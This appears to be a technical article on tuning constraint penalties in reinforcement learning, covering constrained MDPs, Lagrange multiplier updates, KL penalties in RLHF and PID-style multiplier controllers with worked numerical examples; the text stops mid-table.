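# Adaptive constraint tuning in reinforcement learning with Lagrange multipliers and KL controllers

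## Constraints, penalties and the multiplier as a price

Reinforcement learning trains a decision rule, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy maps situations to actions or, in a language model, prompts to responses. A numerical reward scores what the policy does, and training changes the policy to increase the reward. Engineers often also want to keep a second quantity within bounds, such as how often a robot hits something, how much torque it puts through its motors, or how far a chatbot has moved from the model it started as. Adaptive constraint tuning measures this second quantity during training and raises or lowers a penalty on it until the measurement meets a limit.

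### The constrained problem

The usual formalism is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward at each step. The return is the sum of rewards along a run, often with later rewards discounted. Since both the policy and the environment can be random, training aims at the expected return, J(π) for a policy π. A CMDP adds a second stream of numbers, the cost, with its own expected sum J_C(π), and a cost limit d. The problem becomes:

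maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A policy that meets the limit is feasible. With several costs, each has its own limit.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this formalism for Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated robot tasks. By default, the cost is 1 on any step where the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, so a limit of 25 allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. A policy that has no unsafe steps in half its episodes and 50 in each of the others satisfies this limit. There are stricter definitions, such as the one in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which bounds the expected cost from every reachable point onward, not only from the start.

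Ray and colleagues argue for keeping cost separate from reward because safety requirements tend to saturate. Below some level of cost, further reductions no longer make the system usefully safer, and a limit can specify that level directly. They also consider the objection that constraints only move the specification problem, since somebody still has to write the cost function, and an error there can produce an unsafe policy just as an error in the reward can. They reply, partly as conjecture, that people can teach a system costs from human judgements, as they do with rewards, and that a cost such as "do not strike a human" should carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling one particular product.

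### Fixing a weight or fixing a limit

The simpler way to discourage cost is to choose a fixed weight w and train on reward minus w times cost. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the benchmark, illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine and the fare is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. The alternative is to set an acceptable collision rate and adjust the fine until the car meets it.

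Either way, a person chooses one number, but a limit is usually easier to state because it is in the units of the cost, such as collisions per trip or a percentage of maximum torque. A weight is in units of reward per unit of cost, and whoever wrote the reward function often chose the scale of the reward arbitrarily. If every reward doubles, the weight must also double to keep the behaviour the same, while the limit does not change. Ray and colleagues add that designers cannot tell before training which weight corresponds to a given safety specification.

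The same penalty weight can be too small for some tasks and too large for others. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained six simulated robots with the requirement that average torque stay below 25%. With a fixed weight of 0.1, two of them, Swimmer and Humanoid, exceeded the limit. The same weight reduced HalfCheetah's torque to about 14%, but its reward fell from 2,989.5 to −0.4. The adaptive method reached a reward of 1,547.1 on HalfCheetah, with torque slightly over the limit at 26.7%.

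Finding penalty weights that work gets harder as constraints are added. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) gave a simulated character a navigation task with up to three constraints: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off forbidden terrain 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each weight. When the marker constraint was the only one, all seven values satisfied it, and many also gave good navigation. A policy that met every constraint and navigated well came out of 2 of the 49 training runs with two constraints and none of the 343 runs with three.

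Weights are hard to choose partly because they interact. *Human-Centric Active Perception for Autonomous Observation* (2020) lists hand-chosen weights and hand-chosen limits for the same four scenarios. Between the first scenario and the second, only one of the three limits changes, tightening from 180 to 40. In the weighted version, the weight on reward drops from 0.67 to 0.33, the weight on the first cost rises from 0.33 to 0.41, and a new weight of 0.26 is added.

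Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, found the same pattern outside reinforcement learning. They required a classifier to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%, and tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude. None brought the average within a percentage point of 70%. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for an automatically adjusted weight, 15 did. They concede that a finer grid might have turned up a fixed weight that works. They also make an argument about accountability that does not depend on the grid, which is that relaxing a stated limit visibly changes the problem, whereas lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning.

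Limits can be hard to state, though. Roy and colleagues cite earlier work on simulated robots in which researchers first had to train without any constraint to learn the typical range of costs. They instead use only costs that record whether an event happened, so that the limit becomes a frequency between 0 and 1. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may describe the problem better than a limit when a quantity is a mild preference with no natural threshold.

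### The Lagrangian

A standard construction from optimisation theory connects the two approaches. The Lagrangian folds the limit into the objective by means of a multiplier λ, which cannot be negative:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

When λ is fixed, the term λd is a constant that no policy can affect, so maximising L over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning on reward minus λ times cost. The multiplier plays the same role as the hand-set weight w, but its value is found as part of the solution, which is the pair at which the policy maximises L and the multiplier minimises it.

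That second condition enforces the limit. If a policy's cost exceeds d, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L without bound, so an infeasible policy cannot be part of a solution. If the cost is below d, the bracket is negative and any positive λ adds to L, so the minimum is at λ = 0. λ can be positive only when the cost equals d. A limit that the best unconstrained policy already meets therefore has a multiplier of zero, because it does not reduce the reward.

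A penalty can greatly reduce reward even when the constraint is already met. With no penalty, Tessler and colleagues' Walker2d robot used 24.6% torque, within the 25% limit, and earned a reward of 3,364.1. A penalty weight of 0.1 cut the reward to 823.5. The adaptive method's reward was lower still, at 591.6, so an algorithm that adjusts λ is not guaranteed to set it to zero when zero is the right value.

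When the limit does bind, the multiplier has an exact meaning. Write V(d) for the highest return available under limit d, and suppose that at the optimal λ the maximum of L equals V(d). Now take another limit d′ and any policy whose cost is at most d′. Its L cannot exceed V(d), and rearranging gives

J(π) ≤ V(d) + λ(J_C(π) − d) ≤ V(d) + λ(d′ − d)

So the best return under any other limit lies on or below a straight line of slope λ through the point for d. If V is smooth at d, its slope there is also λ. The optimal multiplier is therefore the return gained per unit of extra allowed cost, which is the price of the constraint. It also measures how tight the constraint is, since a high λ means that the limit takes away a lot of return at the margin.

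The argument relies on the maximum of L being equal to V(d), which does not hold in some problems. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example: minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2 and ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε, but every fixed weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every weight above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary.

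In theory, CMDPs avoid this problem. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the two values coincide as long as some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The proof works by showing that V is concave, meaning that each further unit of allowed cost adds no more return than the one before. Intuitively, this is because a policy can randomise. Tossing a coin at the start of each run to choose between two policies gives an average return and cost halfway between theirs, so V can never fall below the straight line joining two achievable points. A neural network of finite size cannot represent every such policy, so in practice the result holds only approximately.

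Even the optimal multiplier may not identify the best policy when it is held fixed. Suppose one policy has return 10 and cost 10, another has return 0 and cost 0, and the cost limit is 6. The best choice is to run the first policy 60% of the time and the second 40%, and the optimal multiplier is 1. With the multiplier fixed at 1, return minus cost is zero for every mixture of the two, so the penalised objective does not favour the 60% mixture.

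### A worked example

For example, let x be the speed of a delivery robot, with a reward of 10x − x² and a cost of 2x, which must not exceed 6. Without the constraint, the reward peaks at x = 5, where 10 − 2x = 0. The reward there is 25, but the cost is 10, which is over the limit. The constraint allows speeds up to 3. Since the reward rises with speed until x = 5, the best feasible speed is x = 3, with a reward of 21.

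The Lagrangian is 10x − x² − λ(2x − 6). Setting its derivative with respect to x to zero gives 10 − 2x − 2λ = 0, or x = 5 − λ. Each multiplier thus leads to one speed:

| λ | Speed x | Cost 2x | Reward 10x − x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 21 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 16 |

Only λ = 2 puts the cost at 6. This matches the price, which is the derivative of the best reward with respect to the limit d. For any d up to 10, the best speed is d/2, so the best reward is V(d) = 5d − d²/4. Its derivative is 5 − d/2, which equals 2 at d = 6. Loosening the limit from 6 to 6.1 raises the best reward from 21 to 21.1975, close to the predicted gain of 0.2. Loosening it from 6 to 7 adds 1.75 rather than 2, because the price falls as the limit loosens. The price reaches zero at d = 10 and stays at zero for every looser limit.

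The example also shows that the correct weight depends on the scale of the reward. If the reward doubles to 20x − 2x² and the designer keeps the old weight of 2, the result is x = 4 and a cost of 8, which exceeds the limit of 6. The weight must rise to 4 to meet the same limit.

### Distance from a reference model as a cost

The best-known use of such a penalty in language models is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Usually, the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one response to the other. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) calls the learned reward powerful but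 fragile, because it can carry the labellers' biases, such as a preference for longer answers, into the policy.

The reference policy is a safeguard against that fragility. It is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began, usually after supervised training on good example answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives two reasons for staying near it. The reference already writes fluent, sensible text, and the reward model was trained on similar responses. Further from the reference, a high score may reflect only an error in the reward model. Continuing to raise the score after real quality starts to fall is called over-optimisation.

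The usual measure of how far the policy is from the reference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the log of the probability that the policy gives a response, minus the log of the probability that the reference gives it, averaged over responses drawn from the policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the reference chooses between two replies with equal probability and the policy chooses the first 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19 nats. If the policy always gives a reply that the reference would give one time in a hundred, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

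A cap of k nats on this divergence gives a problem of the same shape as before: maximise the expected reward-model score subject to KL ≤ k. The Lagrangian is

expected score − β(KL − k)

with the KL coefficient β in the role of λ and k in the role of d. As before, the constant βk has no effect on which policy is best. What remains is the standard RLHF objective, expected score minus β times KL. Zhao's phrase for the coefficient is that it "prices movement away from the reference distribution". One difference from a robot's collisions is that this cost depends on the policy's own probabilities, so it changes as the policy changes even if the response is the same.

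The price can again be checked by hand. For a given β, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(score/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the first of the two replies above scores 1 and the second 0, the 80–20 split corresponds to β = 1/ln 4, about 0.72. Differentiating the expected score with respect to the divergence at that split gives the same value, so a further 0.01 nats of divergence would raise the expected score by about 0.007. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, and as β shrinks towards zero, the probability of the highest-scoring reply approaches one.

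### The feedback loop

Automatic tuning is useful because the optimal multiplier is usually not known in advance. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers on each of eight robot tasks, 2,000 runs in all, and found that the value needed to meet a given cost limit varied with both the task and the limit. Researchers disagree about how hard it is in principle to find the optimal multiplier. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the search as relatively simple compared with the learning problem itself, while Spoor and colleagues quote Paternain and colleagues' remark that it "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself".

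Adaptive methods search for the multiplier while the policy trains. The algorithm runs the current policy, measures its average cost, and compares that with a limit set by a person. It raises λ if the cost is above the limit and lowers λ if the cost is below it. The policy then trains on reward minus the new λ times cost, and the cycle repeats. In the delivery robot example, a loop that starts at λ = 0 measures a cost of 10 and raises λ. If λ overshoots to 3, the loop measures a cost of 4 and lowers λ again. λ stops changing only at 2. Bista calls the multiplier a "learned price of constraint violation", and Ramirez and colleagues note that a fixed penalty is the same procedure with the update's step size set to zero.

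The usual methods tune the weight automatically but leave the limit to a person. Ray and colleagues define the limit as "a human-selected hyperparameter", and the Safety Gym tasks come with cost functions but no limits, so the designer must supply them. For the delivery robot, the ordinary loop would lead to λ = 3 with a limit of 4 as readily as it leads to λ = 2 with a limit of 6. A person could use these values of λ to reconsider the limit, but the loop doesn't change it. A smaller group of methods also sets or moves the limit.

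## Updating the multiplier from measured cost

Most Lagrangian methods share one training loop and differ in how they time, scale and smooth its steps. The version below mainly follows *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020). That paper builds the loop on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy.

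### One training iteration

Each iteration begins by running the current policy. Stooke and colleagues ran 104 copies of the environment for 128 steps each, giving a batch of 13,312 steps. Safety Gym episodes last 1,000 steps, so about 13 episodes finish in a typical batch, and their average total cost is the estimate of J_C.

The next step changes the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is a step size chosen in advance. The rule follows from the Lagrangian, whose derivative with respect to λ is −(J_C − d). The solution minimises L over λ, so the update moves λ against this derivative by adding η times the violation. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from going negative, which would reward cost instead of penalising it. This update is dual ascent, and it needs only the measured cost and the limit, not a model of how the policy or the environment produced that cost.

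The policy then trains on the same batch. PPO uses advantages, which estimate how much more reward an action brings than the policy usually gets from the same state. The Lagrangian version also estimates a cost advantage and trains on the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage. An action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1 becomes more likely at λ = 1 and less likely at λ = 3. Stooke and colleagues made eight passes over the batch for each change in λ. The algorithm then collects a new batch with the new policy.

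Implementations differ in whether they update the policy or λ first. Tessler and colleagues' template starts with the policy. The PPO version in the open-source library OmniSafe starts with λ, so the new penalty already applies to the batch where the violation occurred. The example settings in OmniSafe's guide *Lagrangian Methods* use 10 million steps in batches of 20,000, so λ changes only 500 times per run.

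### Why the loop converges

The best policy depends on λ, and the right change in λ depends on the policy's cost. The usual proof handles this by having the policy learn fast and λ learn slowly, an approach that Spoor and colleagues trace to a 2005 paper by Vivek Borkar. λ hardly changes while the policy learns, so learning the policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a fixed penalty. By the time λ has changed noticeably, the policy has adapted, so the measured cost reflects the current penalty.

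Tessler and colleagues set three conditions on the step sizes for λ and the policy. Each sequence of step sizes must sum to infinity, so that the updates don't shrink too quickly to reach a solution. The squares of each sequence must have a finite sum, so that sampling noise averages out. The ratio of λ's step size to the policy's must tend to zero, so that λ changes more slowly than the policy. At update k, step sizes of 1/k for λ and 1/k^0.6 for the policy meet all three conditions.

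Tessler and colleagues prove that the policy and λ converge to a fixed point if the noise is bounded and λ has a maximum value. To show that the fixed point also meets the cost limit, they assume that returns are bounded and that every local minimum of the cost is feasible. The second assumption rules out policies that break the limit but cannot lower their cost through any small change. Training can stop at such a policy however high λ goes.

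The theorem leads to a feasible policy, but not necessarily the best one. Finding the best one depends on the zero duality gap. Each policy's L is a straight line in λ, so the maximum of L over all policies is a convex function of λ. This function, which the multiplier update minimises, has no false minima, even when the policy's own learning problem has many local optima. Because the duality gap is zero, its lowest value equals V(d), the best return under the limit.

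*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* uses this to bound the number of updates. It assumes bounded rewards, Slater's condition, and a learning algorithm that comes within some error δ of the maximum of L at every λ. For any tolerance ε and a single constraint, the loop then needs at most

(λ₀ − λ*)² / (2ηε)

updates, where λ₀ is the starting multiplier and λ* the optimal one. The value it reaches can still be off by ε, by δ, by a term proportional to η, and by an error that depends on how well the network can represent policies. Halving η halves the third of these errors but doubles the bound on the number of updates.

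A small experiment in the same paper shows the effect of δ. An agent had to reach a goal across one of two bridges while avoiding the unsafe one with 99% probability. When an exact shortest-path algorithm found the best policy at every λ, the duality gap fell almost to zero. With a single policy-gradient step per change in λ, the gap shrank more slowly and would settle near zero rather than reach it. The agent learned to use the safe bridge with both methods.

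The assumption about δ is hard to verify for large networks because, as Roy and colleagues point out, current deep reinforcement learning cannot guarantee an optimal policy. Whether the gap is zero also depends on the form of the problem. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the environment's probabilities are known only to within a range and the policy must do well in the worst case. The gap can be positive in this setting, and it returns to zero when the range shrinks to a single value.

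### Violations before the penalty takes effect

These theorems describe where training ends up, but the policies along the way may break the limit for a long time. If λ starts at zero and the update never clips it, λ equals the step size η times the sum of all violations so far. λ therefore reaches λ* only when the violations add up to λ*/η, so a smaller step size requires a larger total.

In the delivery robot example, λ* is 2 and the limit is 6. Suppose the robot finds its best speed for the current λ in every iteration. With η = 0.25, the measured costs are 10, 8, 7, 6.5 and so on. The total excess over the limit is 8, and it takes six updates to bring the cost within 0.1 of the limit. With η = 0.01, the total excess is 200, and reaching that point takes 183 updates. In both cases, every policy's cost exceeds the limit.

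Violations do no damage in a simulator, but a robot learning in the real world can wear out its parts or hit its surroundings. Stooke and colleagues therefore object to slow multipliers and aim to satisfy the limit at every iteration, not only at the end.

Starting λ above zero can reduce the number of updates it needs to reach a suitable value. In a simulated Mars rover task where the constraint limited the probability of crashing into a rock, Tessler and colleagues started λ at 0.6, with a step size of 0.000025. A probability can exceed its limit by at most 1, so reaching 0.6 from zero would have taken at least 24,000 updates. However, according to OmniSafe's guide, the reward may suffer if either the initial λ or its step size is too large.

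A larger step size also shortens the approach, but it weakens the separation of speeds that the proof relies on, and the cost and multiplier can start to swing around their final values. To avoid such swings on their robot tasks, Tessler and colleagues used a step size of 0.0000005 and let it decay. Library defaults are much larger. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the open-source library SafePO, lists a step size of 0.035 for λ and 0.0003 for the policy. These two numbers are not directly comparable, because they apply to quantities in different units and the policy takes many steps for each change in λ. But the theorem requires λ to become ever slower relative to the policy, and nothing in these settings makes that happen.

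The policy may keep changing even after λ settles. In Section 1's example, two policies have costs of 10 and 0, and the limit is 6. The costly policy is best if λ is just below 1, and the other is best if λ is just above 1, so λ hovers around 1 and the policy switches between the two. Since λ stays bounded, the violations must average out to zero, so the average cost over many iterations approaches 6. But no single iteration has a policy with that cost, and the final policy may have a cost of 10.

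### Scaling and smoothing

Practical implementations add several steps to the basic loop. The first is to divide the policy's training signal by 1 + λ:

(reward advantage − λ × cost advantage) / (1 + λ)

Without the division by 1 + λ, a large λ produces a large signal, and Stooke and colleagues warn that the resulting change in the policy can destabilise learning. At λ = 99, the division changes the weights on reward and cost from 1 and 99 to 0.01 and 0.99. The divided weights always sum to one, and the best policy for a given λ stays the same. However, a high penalty slows learning about reward. At λ = 9, the reward has only a tenth of its original weight.

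A second choice concerns the value estimates, which predict future reward or cost from each state and are used to compute advantages. Tessler and colleagues train one network to predict reward minus λ times cost, so its predictions become outdated whenever λ changes. Suppose a state leads to a future reward of 20 and a future cost of 10. If λ rises from 1 to 2, the combined value falls from 10 to zero, but the network still predicts about 10 until it has learned from new data. Stooke and colleagues instead estimate reward and cost separately, which requires learning an additional quantity. They combine the two estimates with the current λ, so a sudden change in the penalty takes effect at once.

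The cost measurement is noisy. If the costs of individual episodes have a standard deviation of 25, for example, the average of 13 episodes has a standard error of about 7. The basic update is fairly robust to this noise because positive and negative errors tend to cancel as they accumulate in λ. Noise is a bigger problem for controllers that also react directly to the latest cost or to its change, because it passes straight into λ. Stooke and colleagues smooth the term that reacts to the latest violation with a moving average that gives 95% weight to its old value and 5% to the new measurement. This filters out much of the noise but delays the response. After a sudden jump in cost, the average takes about 14 iterations to move halfway to the new level.

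The scale of the reward also affects how long the loop takes to settle. If every reward becomes ten times larger, so does λ*, and at the same step size the violations must add up to ten times as much before λ reaches it. The policy that an ideal loop settles on stays the same, and only in that sense does the method of Tessler and colleagues have the insensitivity to reward scale that they list as an advantage.

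Stooke and colleagues remove this dependence by rescaling the gradients, which are the directions in which the policy's parameters should move to increase the return or the cost. They multiply the cost gradient by the ratio

ρ = (length of the return gradient) / (length of the cost gradient)

and use λρ where the original update has λ. If rewards grow tenfold, ρ grows tenfold as well, so the balance between the two gradients stays the same for any given λ. At λ = 1, reward and cost pull on the policy with equal strength. When the policy settles at a binding limit, the two pulls must cancel, so λ should end up near 1 whatever the units. The price of the constraint, in return per unit of cost, is then λρ and no longer λ alone.

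They tested this on PointGoal1, a Safety Gym task in which a simple robot must reach a series of goals, with a cost limit of 25 and with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without the rescaling, the three runs learned very differently, and with the largest rewards λ was still rising when training ended. With the rescaling, their costs, returns and multipliers were nearly identical. A version that used KL divergence to compare how far reward and cost updates would each move the policy also worked but gave less uniform results.

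Stooke and colleagues suggested a simpler option, normalising the rewards themselves, but did not test it. According to SafePO's documentation, reward normalisation does not consistently help, particularly on two tasks that limit the speed of simulated walking and hopping robots.

### A first step with library defaults

SafePO's documentation illustrates the multiplier update with a limit of 25 and a measured cost of 50. λ starts at 0.001 and has a step size of 0.035. The basic rule would give

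λ = 0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876

After the division by 1 + λ, cost would then have 47% of the weight in the next policy update.

However, according to its documentation, SafePO updates the multiplier with Adam instead of the basic rule. Adam is an optimiser that adjusts the size of each update. It keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and changes λ by the step size times the ratio of the first average to the square root of the second. On the first update, after Adam's standard correction for having no history, this ratio is the violation divided by its absolute value, which is 1 for any cost above the limit. λ therefore rises by about 0.035, to 0.036, and cost has only 3.5% of the weight.

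| Measured cost | Violation | λ after basic rule | λ after Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 1 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.876 | 0.036 |
| 250 | 225 | 7.876 | 0.036 |

If the cost stays at 50, Adam keeps adding 0.035 per update and needs 25 updates to bring the multiplier to 0.876, which the basic rule reaches in one. Adam's smaller step protects training from a single extreme measurement, but a severe violation at the start raises the penalty no faster than a slight one.

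The size of later steps depends on how large the current violation is relative to earlier ones. With Adam's usual settings, the average of squared gradients covers roughly the last thousand updates, which is more than many runs contain. Large violations early in training can therefore make later corrections small.

Averaging recent gradients also delays reversals in λ. Suppose the cost has been 50 for a long time and then drops to 20, below the limit of 25. Each new gradient is −5, but the average is still about 25 when the cost drops, and each update reduces the weight of the old gradients by only a tenth. λ therefore keeps rising for about 17 more updates, whereas the basic rule would lower it immediately.

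A library's documented formula may differ from the update its code performs. OmniSafe (2023) describes its update as λ plus the step size times the violation, but its code passes the violation to the optimiser named in the user's configuration and then clips the result at zero. The formula is exact only if that optimiser is plain gradient descent. A step size of 0.035 can therefore produce very different updates in two experiments that report the same equation.

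### When no policy can meet the limit

All of this assumes that some policy satisfies the limit. If none does, every accurately measured violation is positive, so the basic update raises λ at every iteration. For example, if the step size is 0.01 and the lowest achievable cost is 5 above the limit, λ grows by at least 0.05 per update for as long as training continues. In theory, too, the optimal multiplier for an infeasible problem is infinite.

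Roy and colleagues deliberately gave a simulated character an impossible constraint, never touching the ground, for the first 7.5 million of 10 million training steps, then replaced it with a feasible one. The multiplier grew throughout the impossible phase. Eventually the errors in the value estimates diverged and performance collapsed. They warn that a feasible constraint can cause the same problem if the policy takes a long time to discover how to satisfy it.

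A multiplier that has grown too large also takes time to come down. Suppose the cost is 10 above the limit for 1,000 updates, and the policy then learns to keep it 2 below. Each new update removes only a fifth of what an earlier one added, so λ needs 5,000 updates to return to where it started. Dividing by 1 + λ limits the size of the policy's steps but doesn't stop λ from growing. At λ = 999, the reward has a weight of 0.001, so the policy learns almost nothing about its task.

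Instead of relaxing the limit, designers can restrict the penalty, most simply by capping λ. According to OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* reference page, the library's standard multiplier has an optional upper bound that is off by default. A cap may be lower than the multiplier needed to meet the limit. In the delivery robot example, a cap of 1 keeps the cost at 8 even though a feasible speed exists.

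A cap that is high enough does no harm in principle. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that under Slater's condition, restricting the multipliers to a bounded range leaves the problem unchanged if the range contains an optimal multiplier. The inequality from Section 1 offers a way to find such a range. Applying it to a policy π₀ that meets the limit with room to spare gives

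λ* ≤ (V(d) − J(π₀)) / (d − J_C(π₀))

A delivery robot that stands still has zero reward and zero cost, and the best feasible reward is 21, so λ* is at most 21/6, or 3.5. If V(d) is unknown, using the best unconstrained reward of 25 instead gives a looser bound of about 4.2. The bound becomes useless as the spare room under the cost limit shrinks towards zero, and it does not exist when no policy is feasible. In that case a cap stops λ from growing, but the constraint then becomes a fixed penalty with λ equal to the cap.

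Roy and colleagues instead normalise the multipliers. They assign each constraint k a number z_k, give the reward a constant a₀, and set each weight to

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The reward gets the remaining weight, so all the weights add up to one. With a single constraint, this is the same split as dividing by 1 + λ, but the loop now adjusts the logarithm of λ. Safe RLHF, a method for language models, also adjusts the logarithm. In the experiment with the impossible requirement, the normalised version stayed stable.

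Normalisation leaves little weight for the reward while the policy is still violating constraints. When Roy and colleagues imposed five constraints at once, the character learned to satisfy all of them but failed completely at its navigation task. It could not improve at navigation without temporarily breaking some constraints. They fixed this by adding a sixth constraint, which required the character to reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and by giving the reward that constraint's weight whenever it was larger than the reward's own. The character then met the constraints and reached its goal. The fix requires someone to define success clearly and choose one more limit.

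Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, change how violations accumulate. The basic update corresponds to a running sum, which can grow quickly if the limit is tight and the first policies are unsafe. They replace the sum with a weighted average:

I ← I + w(violation − I)

Here w is a constant between 0 and 1, and λ includes I multiplied by a gain. Because I is an average of violations, it cannot exceed the largest of them, so this part of the penalty stays bounded.

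The drawback is that old violations fade from the average. If the policy meets the limit exactly, the violation is zero, so I decays towards zero and the penalty that was holding the cost down disappears with it. The loop can therefore settle only where some violation remains. For the delivery robot, whose limit is 6, the cost settles at about 7.3 if λ equals the averaged violation and at about 6.2 if λ is ten times the averaged violation. Stooke and colleagues keep the ordinary sum in their controller because it removes a lasting violation.

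Zhang and colleagues' algorithm listing also differs from their equation. In the listing, I changes only when the violation is larger than I, so it can rise but never fall. This preserves the penalty but cannot correct one that has become too large. On two Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 25, their complete method earned the highest returns of the six methods compared and violated the limit less during training. Their method also chose the action with the lowest predicted cost from several candidates and estimated costs differently, so the comparison does not show how much the averaging contributed.

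## Oscillation, overshoot and the controllers that reduce them

The basic update adds up violations, so λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling quickly. λ peaks when the cost reaches the limit. By then the penalty is larger than necessary, so the cost keeps falling. λ then shrinks until the cost climbs back to the limit, by which point the penalty is too small to keep the cost from rising further. Stooke and colleagues recorded this pattern on DoggoButton1, a Safety Gym task in which a four-legged robot presses buttons while avoiding hazards. With a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

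### Why the multiplier behaves like a spring

The delivery robot in Section 2 never swung around its limit, because it found the best speed for each λ immediately. A real policy changes gradually. Suppose instead that the robot changes its speed in proportion to the slope of its penalised reward, while λ grows at a rate of α times the violation:

dx/dt = 10 − 2x − 2λ

dλ/dt = α(2x − 6)

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

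d²x/dt² + 2 dx/dt + 4α(x − 3) = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The multiplier acts as the spring, pulling the speed towards 3, where the cost is 6. The solutions are built from terms of the form e^(st), where s² + 2s + 4α = 0, so s = −1 ± √(1 − 4α). If α is at most 1/4, both values of s are real and the speed settles without oscillating. If α is larger, they are complex and the speed oscillates.

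With α = 4 and a start at x = 5 and λ = 0, the first swings are as follows.

| Time | Cost | λ | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | Start |
| 0.47 | 6 | 4.5 | λ peaks |
| 0.81 | 4.2 | 2.9 | Cost reaches its lowest point |
| 1.28 | 6 | 0.9 | λ reaches its lowest point |
| 1.62 | 6.8 | 1.6 | Cost peaks above the limit |

The multiplier λ oscillates around its correct value of 2. Raising α brings the cost down to the limit sooner the first time, but the loop takes just as long to settle, because above α = 1/4 the swings shrink in proportion to e^(−t) regardless of α.

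Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, introduced this scheme for neural networks. For a general objective f to be minimised subject to g(x) = 0, the same steps give

d²x/dt² + A dx/dt + α g ∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

The matrix A acts as friction and comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. Platt and Barr showed that the system converges to a point satisfying the constraint if A is positive definite, meaning there is friction in every direction. *Analog Circuits for Constrained Optimization* describes a circuit that runs these equations with voltages. Stronger constraint forces caused the voltages to make damped oscillations around the constraint.

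For the delivery robot, all the damping comes from the −x² term in the reward. If the reward were 10x, the middle term would vanish and the cost would oscillate around the limit forever.

### Reacting to the current cost

In control engineering, an integral controller sets a signal from the accumulated error, and it often oscillates slowly. The standard remedy is PID control, which adds a proportional term for the present error and a derivative term for its rate of change. Stooke and colleagues applied PID control to the Lagrange multiplier.

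With a proportional term, λ is α times the accumulated violation plus β times the current one. (This β is a gain and has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) The robot's equation becomes

d²x/dt² + (2 + 4β) dx/dt + 4α(x − 3) = 0

The new term damps the oscillation without changing the equilibrium. With α = 1 and β = 0, the cost falls to about 5.3 and then rises to about 6.1. With β = 0.5, the condition on s becomes s² + 4s + 4 = 0, whose only root is −2, so the oscillation disappears and the cost also settles faster. In this case λ jumps to 0.5 × 4 = 2, which happens to be its equilibrium value, and stays there because the accumulated part grows exactly as fast as the proportional part shrinks.

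A derivative term with gain γ multiplies the first term of the equation by 1 + 4γ, which is like hanging a heavier weight on the spring. It slows a rise in cost, but it slows a fall just as much, and by itself it makes the robot's swings last longer. If the cost is a curved function of the policy's parameters, there is a further force that depends on the curvature. Stooke and colleagues call this effect predictive but warn that it may cause instability. Their practical rule therefore counts only rises in cost. In each iteration it computes:

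Δ = J_C − d (the current violation)

∂ = max(0, J_C − previous J_C) (the rise in cost)

I ← max(0, I + Δ) (the running sum)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

It then stores J_C for the next iteration. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the basic update. The floor under I prevents a long safe period from building up a negative sum, which would delay the penalty when the cost next rises.

For example, take a limit of 25, gains of K_P = 0.05, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1, a running sum of 100 and a previous cost of 20.

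| Cost | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | λ |
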